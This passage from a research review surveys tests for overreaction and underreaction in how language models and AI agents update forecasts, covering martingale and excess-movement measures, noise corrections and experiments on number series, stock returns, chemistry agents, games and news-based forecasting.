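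The test also can't detect that an agent missed a piece of news, because the agent's beliefs are rational for someone who hasn't read it. The formula applies only to probabilities. To test forecasts of a price or profit, the tester also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was, because a $10 change might be large for one share and trivial for another.

Measuring excess movement can reveal faults that comparing forecasts with outcomes misses. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who bases each forecast only on the latest signal. If half of the events happen, this person is perfectly calibrated, meaning that events they call 75% likely happen 75% of the time. But their beliefs keep swinging, so they fail the excess movement test badly.

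### Predictable changes of mind

If an agent could predict that tomorrow's news would lower its estimate, it should lower the estimate today. A sequence with no predictable direction is called a martingale, and a rational forecaster's beliefs form one. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for this with a regression across many questions:

new belief − old belief = constant + *M* × old belief

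The martingale slope *M* is zero for a rational forecaster. A negative slope means that high beliefs tend to fall and low ones to rise, which suggests overreaction. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall, which suggests entrenchment, a shift further toward what the agent already thought.

Suppose the agent that ignores earlier beliefs follows two groups of companies, one where each company has a 10% chance of a bid and one where each has a 90% chance, and sees the same kind of headline in both. After one day of news, its average belief has risen from 10% to 43% in the first group and fallen from 90% to 57% in the second. The slope of the change in belief against the starting belief is −0.83. A rational agent's beliefs about individual companies would change, but its group averages would stay at 10% and 90%.

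He et al. applied the test to reasoning as well as to outside evidence. They had a second language model, the judge, read a model's output and estimate the model's belief near the beginning and at the end. They mostly found entrenchment in forecasting and other open-ended tasks.

*M* does not detect a shift that is the same for every estimate, because the regression's constant absorbs it. For example, if an agent adds five points to every estimate whenever it reads anything, *M* stays at zero. That agent's excess movement would be positive on questions where it starts below 50% and negative where it starts above.

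A bad starting belief can look like overreaction in both tests. Suppose an agent initially assigns a 5% probability to events that happen 10% of the time and 95% to events that happen 90% of the time. However well it handles the news, its average belief must rise from 5% to 10% for the first group and fall from 95% to 90% for the second by the time the outcomes are known. Excess movement is then positive and the martingale slope is negative, even if the agent's only mistake was its starting belief.

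### Known answers and human crowds

The most direct test is to compare the agent's answer with the correct one. This requires a task where the experimenter controls how the evidence is generated, such as drawing beads from a box or numbers from a formula. In the takeover example, the agent that goes to 75% is 50 points too high. Unlike the regressions, this test shows how large each mistake is. By varying the starting beliefs and the strength of the evidence, a researcher can also estimate how much weight the agent gives to its earlier beliefs and how much to news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler needed this control to compare weak and strong signals.

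For number series, the right forecast depends on persistence, the share of each value that carries over to the next. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses series with persistence ranging from none to all, and shows the model 40 past values before it forecasts. If half of each value carries over and the series varies around zero, the right forecast after a 10 is 5. But a forecaster who has to infer the persistence from 40 values can't know it exactly, so even a perfect forecaster would be slightly off from the experimenter's answer.

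Real headlines rarely have a known likelihood ratio, though, and an agent might handle beads well and rumors badly.

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, measured models' reactions to real news against those of human forecasters. They collected 1,613 pairs of a yes-or-no question and a news item. The questions came from the forecasting website Metaculus and had at least 100 forecasts each. For each pair, they compared the change in a model's belief with the change in the crowd's forecast. One measure is how often both go up, both go down or both stay about the same. Another is the average squared gap between the two changes. The squared gap alone doesn't reveal overreaction, because if the crowd's forecast rises by 15 points, a model that rises by 5 gets the same score as one that rises by 25.

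They don't use outcomes because an outcome is a poor standard for judging a single update. An agent that put the chance at 25% before a bid arrived may have judged the evidence correctly at the time. But comparing the agent with the crowd instead assumes that the crowd updates well. Individual forecasters in Augenblick and Rabin's data moved too much, while averages of economic forecasts tend to move too little. If the crowd updates too little, an agent that updates correctly will appear to overreact.

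Matching news to changes in the crowd's beliefs is also hard. Yuan and colleagues treated each new comment on a question as a sign of possible news, searched for articles from the week before it, and kept the one most similar to the comment. They measured changes in belief from the date of the question to the date of the article, so the crowd could follow everything that happened in between, while the model read only that one article.

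A formula also converted the crowd's probabilities, so that a rise from 50% to 90% counted as a rise from 50% to 70%. A model whose unconverted probability rose from 50% to 90% would therefore seem to overshoot by 20 points.

### When noise looks like overreaction

Researchers can't observe an agent's beliefs directly, so they ask the agent for a number, have a judge model estimate one from the agent's reasoning, or infer one from its actions. All of these measurements contain errors. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that these errors can make even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact.

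Imagine an agent whose belief stays at 30% all week. On Tuesday the judge misreads it as 40%, and on Wednesday reads it correctly. The record shows a rise followed by a fall, with nothing learned. In the martingale regression, Tuesday's high reading appears as a high old belief followed by a drop, so the slope becomes negative. For a rational agent, the slope comes out at

−(variance of the reading errors) ÷ (variance of the true beliefs + variance of the reading errors)

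If true beliefs typically differ from their average by 20 points and readings are typically off by 10, the slope is −0.2.

The same errors add twice their variance to excess movement at every update. A rational agent that starts at 10% and follows a question to its outcome should have a total movement of 0.09 on average. Reading errors of only five points would add about 0.1 over 20 updates, more than doubling the total.

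Augenblick and Rabin had already derived this effect for excess movement, but they judged it too small to explain their results on people. Akke and colleagues wanted to remove it. (Claude Opus 4.8 noticed the bias while searching for bugs, though its proposed fix did not fully work.) For the martingale slope, they bring in the belief from one step earlier:

corrected slope = covariance(next change, previous belief) ÷ covariance(current belief, previous belief)

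An error in measuring Tuesday's belief affects both the measured belief and the measured change from Tuesday to Wednesday, which biases the slope between them. Using Monday's reading as the reference removes this bias because its error is separate. The correction needs at least three consecutive beliefs, so it can't be used on a single before-and-after pair. Noise pushes the slope down, so it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found.

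The correction for excess movement subtracts an estimate of the noise, calculated from consecutive changes. A misreading that adds ten points to one change takes ten points off the next, so the average of −2 × (one change × the next change) estimates how much movement the noise adds per step. If the estimate is negative, nothing is subtracted.

Akke and colleagues tested both corrections on 300 simulated runs of a perfectly rational agent, after adding about as much noise as in their real data. The uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the uncorrected excess movement was +0.024, both clearly different from zero. After correction they were +0.002 and −0.001, and neither differed reliably from zero. The corrections assume that errors average zero and that one error is unrelated to the next. A judge that always overstates an agent's confidence would violate the first assumption.

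The corrections also have a serious weakness, because they can miss real overreaction that looks like noise. If an agent ignores its earlier beliefs, each new belief depends only on the latest item, so its beliefs jump around as randomly as a series of misreadings. If the items are independent apart from their link to the outcome, both corrected measures are zero on average once the agent has read its first item. Corrected excess movement would also be too low for an agent whose belief jumps on news and slips back the next day. Because the corrections can hide overreaction, it is more convincing that the models in Akke and colleagues' chemistry experiments still overreacted after the correction.

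A researcher can partly separate the judge's noise from the agent's by having the judge read the same answer several times and asking the agent the same question several times with no new information. Disagreement between the judge's readings of one answer is measurement error, but differences between the agent's own answers may be a real fault. Augenblick and Rabin make the same point about people whose beliefs actually change at random. An agent that trades on such changes loses money.

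The error-on-revision coefficient has the same weakness, since a forecast that is too high by accident raises the revision and lowers the error. Bordalo and colleagues guarded against this by comparing errors in forecasts for one date with revisions to forecasts for another, and still found overreaction. This safeguard works only if the accidental errors in the two forecasts are unrelated, which is doubtful when a model gives both in one reply. Because noise biases all three tests in the same direction, their agreement is weak evidence of overreaction unless researchers have corrected for the noise.

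### How the tests can disagree

The tests need different data, and this often decides which one a researcher can use:

| Test | Outcomes | Beliefs | Known data process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-on-revision coefficient | Needed | Two forecasts of the same value | Not needed |
| Excess movement | Helpful | At least two in a row | Not needed |
| Martingale slope | Not needed | Two in a row, or three to correct for noise | Not needed |
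| Distance from the Bayesian answer | Not needed | One after the news, with a known starting point | Needed |
| Distance from a crowd | Not needed | One before and one after, from agent and crowd | Not needed |

The choice can also decide the result. An earlier table included an agent that gives half weight both to its earlier beliefs and to the news. Here are its results in the takeover example after one day of news, with exact readings of its beliefs:

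| Test | Cases | Result | Apparent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-on-revision coefficient | Companies starting at 10% | +0.13 | Underreaction |
| Error-on-revision coefficient | Equal numbers starting at 10% and 90% | −0.74 | Overreaction |
| Excess movement | Companies starting at 10% | +0.11 | Overreaction |
| Excess movement | Companies starting at 50% | 0 | None |
| Martingale slope | Equal numbers starting at 10% and 90% | −0.33 | Overreaction |
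| Distance from the Bayesian answer | Headline, starting at 10% | 37% instead of 25% | Overreaction |
| Distance from the Bayesian answer | Headline, starting at 50% | 63% instead of 75% | Underreaction |
| Distance from a crowd | Headline, crowd goes from 10% to 50% | 13 points short | Underreaction |

These results are all calculated correctly. They differ because the agent has two faults, and each test responds to a different mixture of them. Among companies that all start at 10%, the agent's neglect of the base rate raises its belief with or without a headline, and the constant in the error-on-revision regression absorbs most of that rise. The remaining difference in belief between companies with and without the headline is too small, because the agent gives the news only half weight. Adding companies that start at 90% turns the coefficient negative, because the same neglect lowers the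 agent's belief about them, and a single constant cannot absorb both the rise and the fall.

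## Experiments with number series and repeated choices

Researchers have tested language models on several laboratory tasks with known right answers, most of them first designed for people. The models overreact to recent news in most of the numerical tasks, and five fairly recent models also did so when choosing chemistry experiments. Studies of poker, criminal trials and long games report something closer to underreaction. Part of the disagreement may come from a single fault that looks different early and late in a sequence of evidence.

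### A forecasting game

Afrouzi and colleagues recruited about 207 people online and gave each a series of numbers with one of six levels of persistence, from 0 (none) to 1 (a random walk). Everyone first saw a graph of 40 past values and then completed 40 rounds. In each round, they forecast the next two values and then saw the first. They therefore forecast each value twice, which the error-on-revision coefficient requires. People overreacted most when persistence was low.

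Gao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, play the same game with a list of numbers instead of the graph. The table shows its results before any retraining, beside those of a hypothetical forecaster who always predicts no change. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the forecasts for the next value. The spread of the correct forecasts follows from the rule that generates the series.

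| Persistence | Error-on-revision coefficient | Coefficient if always predicting no change | Spread of the model's forecasts | Spread of correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.5 | 18.9 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.4 | 21.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.3 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.2 | 24.9 | 15.0 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.1 | 34.5 | 26.7 |
| 1 | −0.260 | 0 | 164 | Depends on the path |

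All six coefficients are negative, and they move closer to zero as persistence rises, as they did for people. The spreads show more clearly how large the mistakes were. When the series has no persistence, the correct forecast is always zero, but the model's forecasts typically missed zero by 19, almost as much as the series' standard deviation of 20.

A forecaster who simply repeated the latest value would do about equally badly there, with a coefficient of −0.5. The question may have encouraged this. Gao and colleagues asked the model for the change from the latest value, because people seem to start from that value too, and "no change" is an easy answer. (Erratic forecasts of the same size would produce similar figures, so the table can't prove that the model was copying.)

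However, copying the latest value doesn't explain the model's score of −0.260 on the random walk in the bottom row. The latest value is the correct forecast in a random walk, so a forecaster who repeated it would score zero. The model's score may be negative because it extrapolated the latest move, or because its forecasts contained random errors, which also lower this coefficient.

Gao and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference. Adding a paragraph that explained extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it improved the coefficient from −0.260 to −0.150 for the random walk. This warning helped least for the series with no persistence, where the bias was largest and the coefficient improved only from −0.456 to −0.438.

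Not every model forecasts this badly. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) showed the series as graphs to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and asked for the next values, not the changes. They then worked out how much persistence each model's forecasts implied. One step ahead, the forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied about the right amount. Those from three models that the paper classes as smaller, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, implied too much, especially for series that had little. All six models answered the same question, so the wording can't explain the difference between them.

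The three larger models did worse in two variants of the game. In one, they had to forecast five steps ahead, and they too seemed to overestimate persistence. The method may exaggerate this error. If the true persistence is 0.2, the correct forecast carries over 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03%, of the latest value. A model that carried over 1% would be making a trivial mistake, but its perceived persistence, calculated as the fifth root of 1%, would be 0.4.

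In the other variant, Bini and colleagues told the models what kind of equation produced the series, and their one-step forecasts became more biased. Afrouzi and colleagues had found that the same explanation made no difference to people. Bini and colleagues suggest that extra information, even useful information, can overload a model. Developers therefore can't assume that describing a market's statistics in the prompt will improve an agent's forecasts.

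### Stock returns without names

Artificial series are unlike most of what a trading agent reads, so researchers also tested models on real stock returns with the names and dates removed. They can't calculate the correct forecast, because no known rule generates these returns, but they can compare how a model uses past returns with how past returns actually relate to later ones.

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) used contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected them to do in the coming week. GPT-4o received the previous 12 weeks of returns for the same stocks and ranked them. Like the people, it favored stocks that had risen, and it gave the latest week the most weight, then the week before, and so on. Returns on these stocks tended to reverse from week to week, so the model's rankings were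 weakly negatively related to the next week's returns.

The model favored recent winners again when it saw price charts instead of numbers. It also gave most weight to recent returns when forecasting the S&P 500, and Claude's forecasts of the index had a correlation of 0.78 with GPT-4o's. People reacted more to recent losses than to recent gains, but GPT-4o did the reverse. An agent built on it might therefore be quicker to buy after a rise than to sell after a fall, though Chen and colleagues asked only for rankings, not trades.

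Gao and colleagues ran a similar test with Qwen3-32B on S&P 500 companies from 2016 to 2024, giving it 12 months of returns and asking for the next month's. The weight on the latest month was 0.394, so if one stock had returned 10 percentage points more than another last month, the model forecast that it would return about 4 points more next month. It actually returned about half a point less, though this reversal was statistically weak. Past returns accounted for 63% of the variation in the model's forecasts, after adjusting for company and month, but less than 1% of the variation in actual returns.

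The most recent month had a weight of 0.394, the month before had 0.111, and most earlier months had about 0.03. The small weights may be reasonable, since stocks that have done well for several months have often kept doing well, but a weight of 0.394 on a single month is much harder to defend. The warning about extrapolation cut that weight to 0.234, while the instruction to be a rational investor raised it to 0.430.

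These experiments are strong evidence of extrapolation but weaker evidence of how models react to news. A list of returns contains no event, source or base rate, and a model might treat a headline about a merger quite differently from a column of figures.

### Choosing again and again

Forecasts alone can't show whether an agent would act too often. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) came closer to testing this by having models make choices. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and 110 people each played one of four games for 100 rounds. In every round, the player picked option A or B and then saw the payoffs from both. Nobody told the players the odds. Some model agents saw past rounds only as earlier messages in a chat, while others received a complete list of past results in each new prompt.

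Horowitz and Plonsky then checked how often three simple rules would have made the same choices. These are averages over the four games:

| Rule | Gemini, chat | Gemini, list | GPT, chat | GPT, list | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick whatever paid more last round | 91% | 84% | 78% | 82% | 67% |
| Stay after a gain, otherwise switch | 76% | 62% | 88% | 71% | 50% |
| Pick whatever has paid more on average | 57% | 67% | 51% | 61% | 65% |

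The top two rules use only the last round, and one or the other best matches every version of the models. The third rule uses the whole history. It matched people's choices almost as well as the last-round rule did, so people seem to have been doing something more complicated.

In one of the games, this habit lowers earnings. In each round, either B pays 9 and A pays nothing, or A pays 6 and B pays nothing, with equal chances. A player who always picks B earns 4.5 per round on average. A player who picks whichever option paid more in the last round earns 3.75 on average and switches in about half of the rounds. In the chat version, every choice by both models matched this last-round rule. The result is churn, although the game charged nothing for switching.

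In another game, option A always pays nothing, while option B pays 1 nine times out of ten and loses 10 the rest of the time, so B loses a little on average. After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided B for one round and then went back to it. Overall they picked B in 74% to 90% of rounds, compared with 71% for people. The loss had too much influence on the next choice and too little on all the later ones. People, by contrast, were least sensitive to a rare event three rounds after it happened, and then grew more wary again over the next dozen rounds or so.

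Some of the models' short memory also came from how the prompt presented the history. In a game where B never paid less than A and often paid more, Gemini picked B 96% of the time when it had the full list, but only 67% of the time in the chat version. The list did not help in every case, as the table shows.

Horowitz and Plonsky did not ask the players to estimate the odds, so a model that switches after every loss might have changed its estimate, or it might be following a habit without any estimate. Both models date from 2024 and were cheap even then, so their 91% and 88% are poor guides to what a current agent would do.

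### Two pieces of news at once

In *Bridging Expectation Signals*, Wang and Liu (2026) tested how models' forecasts respond to economic news. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 each played either the head of a household or the chief executive of a firm who expected growth of 3% over the next year. Wang and Liu then told the models that their own income or firm's performance had risen or fallen by 5%, and that national output had risen or fallen by 5%. In 720 trials, news about the household or firm changed the forecasts more than national news did, although the difference was tiny when DeepSeek played the head of a household.

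All three models also reacted more strongly to bad news than to good news in both roles. In the household role, for example, GPT-4o raised its forecast from 3% to 7% after two pieces of good news but cut it from 3% to −5% after two pieces of bad news.

Wang and Liu also fitted a version of the Kalman filter, a standard formula for combining an earlier estimate with new signals. They found weights of 0.48 to 0.89 on the earlier forecast and concluded that the models discount what they previously believed. Their design can't support that conclusion, because the earlier forecast was 3% in every trial and the data can't show how the answers would change with a different one. GPT-4o's answers as a household averaged 1.4%, which is about 0.48 times 3%, and the average was this low because bad news moved the answers more than good news did. The prompt also didn't include how reliable either piece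 of news was, so there is no correct reaction to compare the models' answers with.

### Newer models in a chemistry laboratory

The best test of more recent models comes from Akke and colleagues, who studied GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 as research agents with a small budget for experiments. In one of seven tasks, the agent looks for the best recipe for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of 4 bases, 12 ligands, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures. In each of ten rounds, it proposes five recipes and receives their results from a table of real measurements. The other tasks involve proteins, small peptides, metal catalysts and materials for solar cells. In the basic setup, every prompt repeats the results of all earlier experiments.

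Akke and colleagues tracked the agents' beliefs by having another model, GPT-5-mini, read their reasoning after each round and estimate how likely the agent thought each ingredient was to belong to the best recipe. This produced belief records for 1,350 runs on six of the seven tasks. The method did not suit the seventh, catalyst recipes, which mix metals in varying proportions. As a check, the researchers also inferred beliefs from the experiments each agent chose. The two sets of beliefs had a correlation of 0.76, so the agents generally acted on what they wrote about new data.

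All five models overreacted in every round, as measured by both excess movement and the martingale slope, even after the correction for noise. Beliefs moved most after the first results, about three times as much as in later rounds. An agent that has seen no data has the most to learn, so a large first move is not a fault in itself, but Akke and colleagues conclude that the first few results overwrote most of what the agents had believed beforehand.

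A bad starting belief can look like overreaction in both tests, and an agent might begin with too much confidence in a ligand it has read about. To help check this, the researchers varied the prompts. One version gave the real chemical names, another gave generic labels with the chemical properties, and a third disguised the task as a choice among items such as cars, animals and trees. The agents overreacted to a similar degree in all three, so mistaken chemistry is unlikely to be the main cause. They may still have started the disguised task with arbitrary favorites and been too confident in them.

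A separate problem was that the agents kept proposing recipes close to those they had already tried. They talked about exploring in 92% of their reasoning records, but how much they said they wanted to explore was unrelated to how new or unusual their next experiments were. Instructing them to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty changed nothing, but a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each recipe helped somewhat.

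Removing the raw history from the prompt, so that the agent could learn from past results only through the tool, helped more. The agent then tried options of uncertain value about as often as Thompson sampling, a standard method that does so deliberately. Its statements about exploring also matched its choices more closely. The researchers also had to switch off some of the tool's filters, because an agent that couldn't see its past settings kept applying the same ones. However, the agents did not find reliably better recipes, because the effect on their scores varied too much from task to task.

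Akke and colleagues attribute both problems to "context-stickiness", meaning that the models base their decisions on the data in front of them and struggle to reason beyond it. This explanation is plausible, and it would matter for trading agents whose prompts list the latest headlines and prices. The experiment that removed the history supports the explanation for exploration. But it doesn't establish that a shorter prompt would also stop an agent from overreacting, because an agent could choose more varied experiments and still revise its beliefs too much.

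These results also give some reason to doubt that overreaction will disappear as models improve. Bini and colleagues found that larger models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs. GPT-5.4 is far more capable than any model they tested and still overreacted, although its task was harder.

### Poker, trials and long games

In some experiments, models seem to hold on to old beliefs. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, had Llama-3.1-70B play two-player poker and collected 1,084 of its beliefs about the opponent's cards. They compared these with two calculated answers, one based only on the cards and one that also used the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were closer to the card-only answer, which suggests that it learned too little from the betting.

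The difference was only 0.014, though, on a scale that runs to about 1. The model also badly misjudged the cards, putting the chance of a very weak hand at 17% when the right figure was 66%, a severe case of base-rate neglect. When the opponent acted, the model's beliefs moved three to six times too far, but the size and direction of these shifts were almost unrelated to what the action revealed (the correlation was about 0.06).

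Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia, but the term doesn't fit beliefs that move several times too far. They more usefully describe the model as changing its beliefs by roughly the same amount however informative the evidence was. Such a model overreacts to a routine bet and might underreact to a very revealing one.

The courtroom experiments in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* are also hard to interpret. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judged cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They received the evidence in three rounds, with the strongest evidence of guilt either first or last. The models convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, which the paper interprets as primacy bias, the tendency for early evidence to dominate. But as mentioned earlier, convictions fell sharply after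 weak evidence followed strong, which looks more like recency bias.

Neither interpretation is well supported. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases when the strongest evidence came first and in 22% when it came last, even when instructed to follow Bayes' rule. But it had seen different evidence in the two versions by then, so its conviction rates should have differed. Testing for an order effect requires comparing verdicts given after all the evidence has been presented. A sharp fall in the conviction rate could also be justified if the later evidence pointed toward innocence.

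*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) provides better evidence of underreaction. Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated games in which they had to infer each opponent's type from its moves. The researchers asked the models what they believed, and also trained a simple statistical readout to estimate the opponent's type from each model's internal activity. In the simplest game, the beliefs read from Llama's activity at first shifted by about the right amount after each move. Later the shifts became too small and less consistent with the evidence. By round 10, their correlation with the correct updates had fallen to less than half its starting value.

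After many rounds, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's internal activity, and the middle moves were the hardest. This resembles a mixture of primacy and recency, but it shows only which moves remained accessible in the model, not how much each move influenced the next decision.

Sobotka and colleagues also found a gap between belief and action that is relevant to explaining churn. In the repeated games, Llama achieved about a third of the possible improvement over random choices. A player who made the best use of the beliefs in Llama's internal activity would have come close to the maximum. An agent can therefore act badly even when it has fairly good information about its situation, so correcting its beliefs might not be enough to correct its trades.

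### What separates the cases

One difference between the studies is whether the model received new evidence. He and colleagues, whose martingale test mostly found entrenchment, measured how beliefs changed while a model reasoned about a question. Akke and colleagues measured how beliefs changed after new experimental results. They note that earlier studies found entrenchment when models knew a lot about the subject and received no data, and overreaction when models knew little and received weak data. Their chemistry agents had both knowledge and data, and overreacted. An agent reading a news feed is in much the same position, at least when a new item arrives.

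How strongly an agent should react also depends on the task. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a demand-forecasting task from Kremer and colleagues. In one version, weekly demand varies around a fixed level, and after enough weeks the best forecast should hardly respond to the latest figure. In the other, the level keeps jumping, and the best forecast moves about 94% of the way to the latest figure. Kremer and colleagues expected people to overreact in the stable version and underreact in the unstable one. A model that always moved its forecast halfway to the latest figure would make both errors, and the poker results suggest that some models come close to this.

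An item's position in a run could explain the rest. The agent described earlier, which gives its earlier beliefs half weight, starts the takeover example at 10%. Each encouraging headline should multiply its odds by 3, but the first multiplies them by 9, the second by 3 and the third by only 1.7. If the agent starts from even odds, as a player might when facing an unknown opponent, the first item multiplies its odds by the correct 3, and the next two by 1.7 and 1.3. Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern, which this agent produces even though it gives every new item full weight. Base-rate neglect could therefore explain both the chemistry agents' jump at the first results and the shrinking updates in long games.

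This is only a conjecture, but an experimenter could test it by ending a run of good news with one bad item. Suppose two agents start out believing that a bid is 50% likely, then read four encouraging headlines, each three times as likely if a bid is coming. One agent gives its earlier beliefs half their correct weight at each step, and the other keeps its earlier beliefs in full but gives each headline half its correct weight. Both end up at about 90%, when the correct figure is 99%, so both seem to have underreacted. They then read a denial that is three times as likely if there is no bid. The correct belief falls only to 96%. The agent that underweights news falls to 84%, while the one that underweights its earlier beliefs falls to 48% and sells, if its rule is to hold the stock only when a bid is more likely than not.

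## Forecasts of real events with and without news

Researchers who study real events ask a model for a forecast, show it some news and ask again. They judge the change by what later happened or by how human forecasters reacted, because nobody can calculate the correct probability that a bill will pass or a tariff will rise, as experimenters can with beads and number series. The results conflict. News made some forecasts worse, small models seemed to barely respond to it, and newer models changed their forecasts too much in response to evidence from biology.

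### Ten snippets of news

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 150 prediction-market questions, 25 in each of six categories. The questions were from January to July 2025, after the models' training data ended. Each model answered yes or no and gave its confidence, first with only the question and its date, and then with up to ten news snippets published before that date. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the news.

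| Category | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 44 → 56 | 48 → 52 | 40 → 68 | 56 → 60 |
| Sports | 48 → 60 | 48 → 64 | 60 → 56 | 52 → 56 |
| Politics | 68 → 64 | 64 → 68 | 72 → 68 | 64 → 72 |
| Geopolitics | 84 → 80 | 84 → 80 | 88 → 76 | 84 → 84 |
| Technology | 68 → 52 | 64 → 48 | 72 → 64 | 68 → 68 |
| Entertainment | 68 → 56 | 68 → 40 | 64 → 44 | 52 → 56 |
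| All questions | 63 → 61 | 63 → 59 | 66 → 63 | 63 → 66 |

With news, all four models did better in finance, and all but GPT-5 did worse in technology and entertainment. But one answer changes a category score by four points, so many of these changes reflect a single question. Over all 150 questions, GPT-5 gained five correct answers and the other models each lost between three and six. These differences are too small to show that news helps or hurts in general.

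Counting correct answers also hides how far a forecast moved. A model that goes from 10% to 45% still answers no, while one that goes from 49% to 51% changes its answer. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (lower is better), would normally show more, but some of the scores here can't be right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, so its score could be at most 0.34 even if it was completely certain of every wrong answer, but Karkar and Chopra report 0.40. They may have counted the model's confidence in a "no" as its probability of a "yes".

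### Three forecasts that went wrong

Karkar and Chopra also read the models' reasoning and gave an example of each of three faults that appeared after the models saw news: recency bias, trusting rumors too much, and misreading what a term refers to.

Karkar and Chopra illustrate recency bias with a question from June 11, 2025, about whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13. Without news, the model put the chance at 34% and correctly answered no. After reading that the index was "flirting with 6000" and that strategists had raised their targets, it put the chance at 54%. They think the latest headlines outweighed what the model knew before.

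The model's full reasoning, however, suggests that its forecast changed because the news supplied the index's approximate level. Without news, the model lacked that information and gave a separate estimate for each of several levels. It put the chance at about 10% if the index was at 5,800, at 25% to 40% if it was between 5,900 and 5,980, and at 50% to 65% if it had already reached 6,000. The news then placed the index near 6,000, and the new forecast of 54% was within the range the model had already given for that case.

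Even so, 54% was probably too high. The index needed to gain about 0.8% in two trading days. If daily changes have a standard deviation of 1% and no trend, the chance of that is about 28%. The model put the base rate of such gains at about 50%, and its first answer contained much the same mistake, so the error was there before the headlines.

The paper's example of rumor is a question from April 11, 2025, about whether tariffs on China would pass 150% by the end of June, which they did not. According to the main text, the model said no without news and switched to yes after reading headlines from late April and May. In the appendix, however, the model's forecast rose from 12% to 42%, and it answered no both times. The dates are also odd, because a search that stopped at April 11 should not have returned those headlines.

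It is hard to say whether the move from 12% to 42% was too large. It implies that the news was about five times as likely to appear if tariffs were going to pass 150% as if they weren't. But the news was substantial, since it reported that US tariffs had already risen to as much as 145%. The outcome doesn't settle the matter either, because an event with a 42% chance fails to happen 58% of the time.

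The third example is a clearer mistake. Asked whether applications to an academic program called MATS would open in March, the model gave a 58% chance without news. They did open that month. But the search returned unrelated stories about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the forecast fell to 35%. An agent that finds its news by keyword could easily confuse two companies with similar names in the same way.

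None of these examples can establish recency bias. That would require showing a model the same items in a different order, or items of equal value with different dates.

### Coverage as evidence

A larger test shows more clearly how news can make forecasts worse. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) had two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, answer 500 resolved questions, of which 15% turned out yes, with and without articles from a collection of 17.4 million. The paper is mainly about deliberately false articles, but these runs used only genuine ones. The last column gives the chance that a model assigned a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't.

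| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no news | 33% | 0.159 | 71% |
| Qwen, with news | 49% | 0.250 | 72% |
| Qwen, with news, cautious version | 39% | 0.184 | 74% |
| Hermes, no news | 42% | 0.192 | 72% |
| Hermes, with news | 48% | 0.226 | 75% |
| Always answering 15% | 15% | 0.127 | – |

The news made both models slightly better at telling which events would happen. But it also raised their forecasts generally, which hurt their scores more than the useful information helped. Both models would have scored better by answering 15% to every question.

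Qwen's average forecast was already too high without news, and it rose by 16 points with news. A rational forecaster's average would have stayed about the same. Forecasts also rose with the amount of coverage, from an average of 20% when the search found no useful articles to 46% when it found three to five. The models seem to have taken the existence of coverage as evidence that the event would happen.

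The cautious version of Qwen was prompted to avoid this and rely on base rates. The prompt may have helped, but this version also read at most five articles instead of ten, so we can't tell which change made the difference. Both models are small by current standards, and Lu and Zhang note that larger ones may be more skeptical.

### Models that seem to move too little

Yuan and colleagues compared six models with the crowd on Metaculus and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the models' updates were far too small. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they were no larger than those in Lu and Zhang's test. Three were versions of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason before answering, and the other three were ordinary models of the same sizes.

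The models' forecasts matched the crowd's direction (up, down or no change) in only 22% to 35% of cases, while random guessing would score 33%. The models did better when the researchers asked which way the news should move the forecast instead of asking for probabilities. On this question, the two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd 47% and 49% of the time, and tended to answer "no change" when they were wrong. The smallest reasoning model often answered "up" when the crowd had moved down or not at all, which Yuan and colleagues describe as noisy overreaction.

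The conclusion overstates the evidence that the updates were too small. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, points out that the main text never directly compares the size of the models' updates with the crowd's. The average squared gap can't show whether the models or the crowd moved further.

The answer format may also have made the models look slow to update. They gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so a model that used whole numbers could not change its forecast by less than about ten points. The crowd's forecast could change by one point, and the researchers counted any such change as a move. If the crowd went from 30% to 32% and a model reasonably stayed at 3 out of 10, the model was marked wrong.

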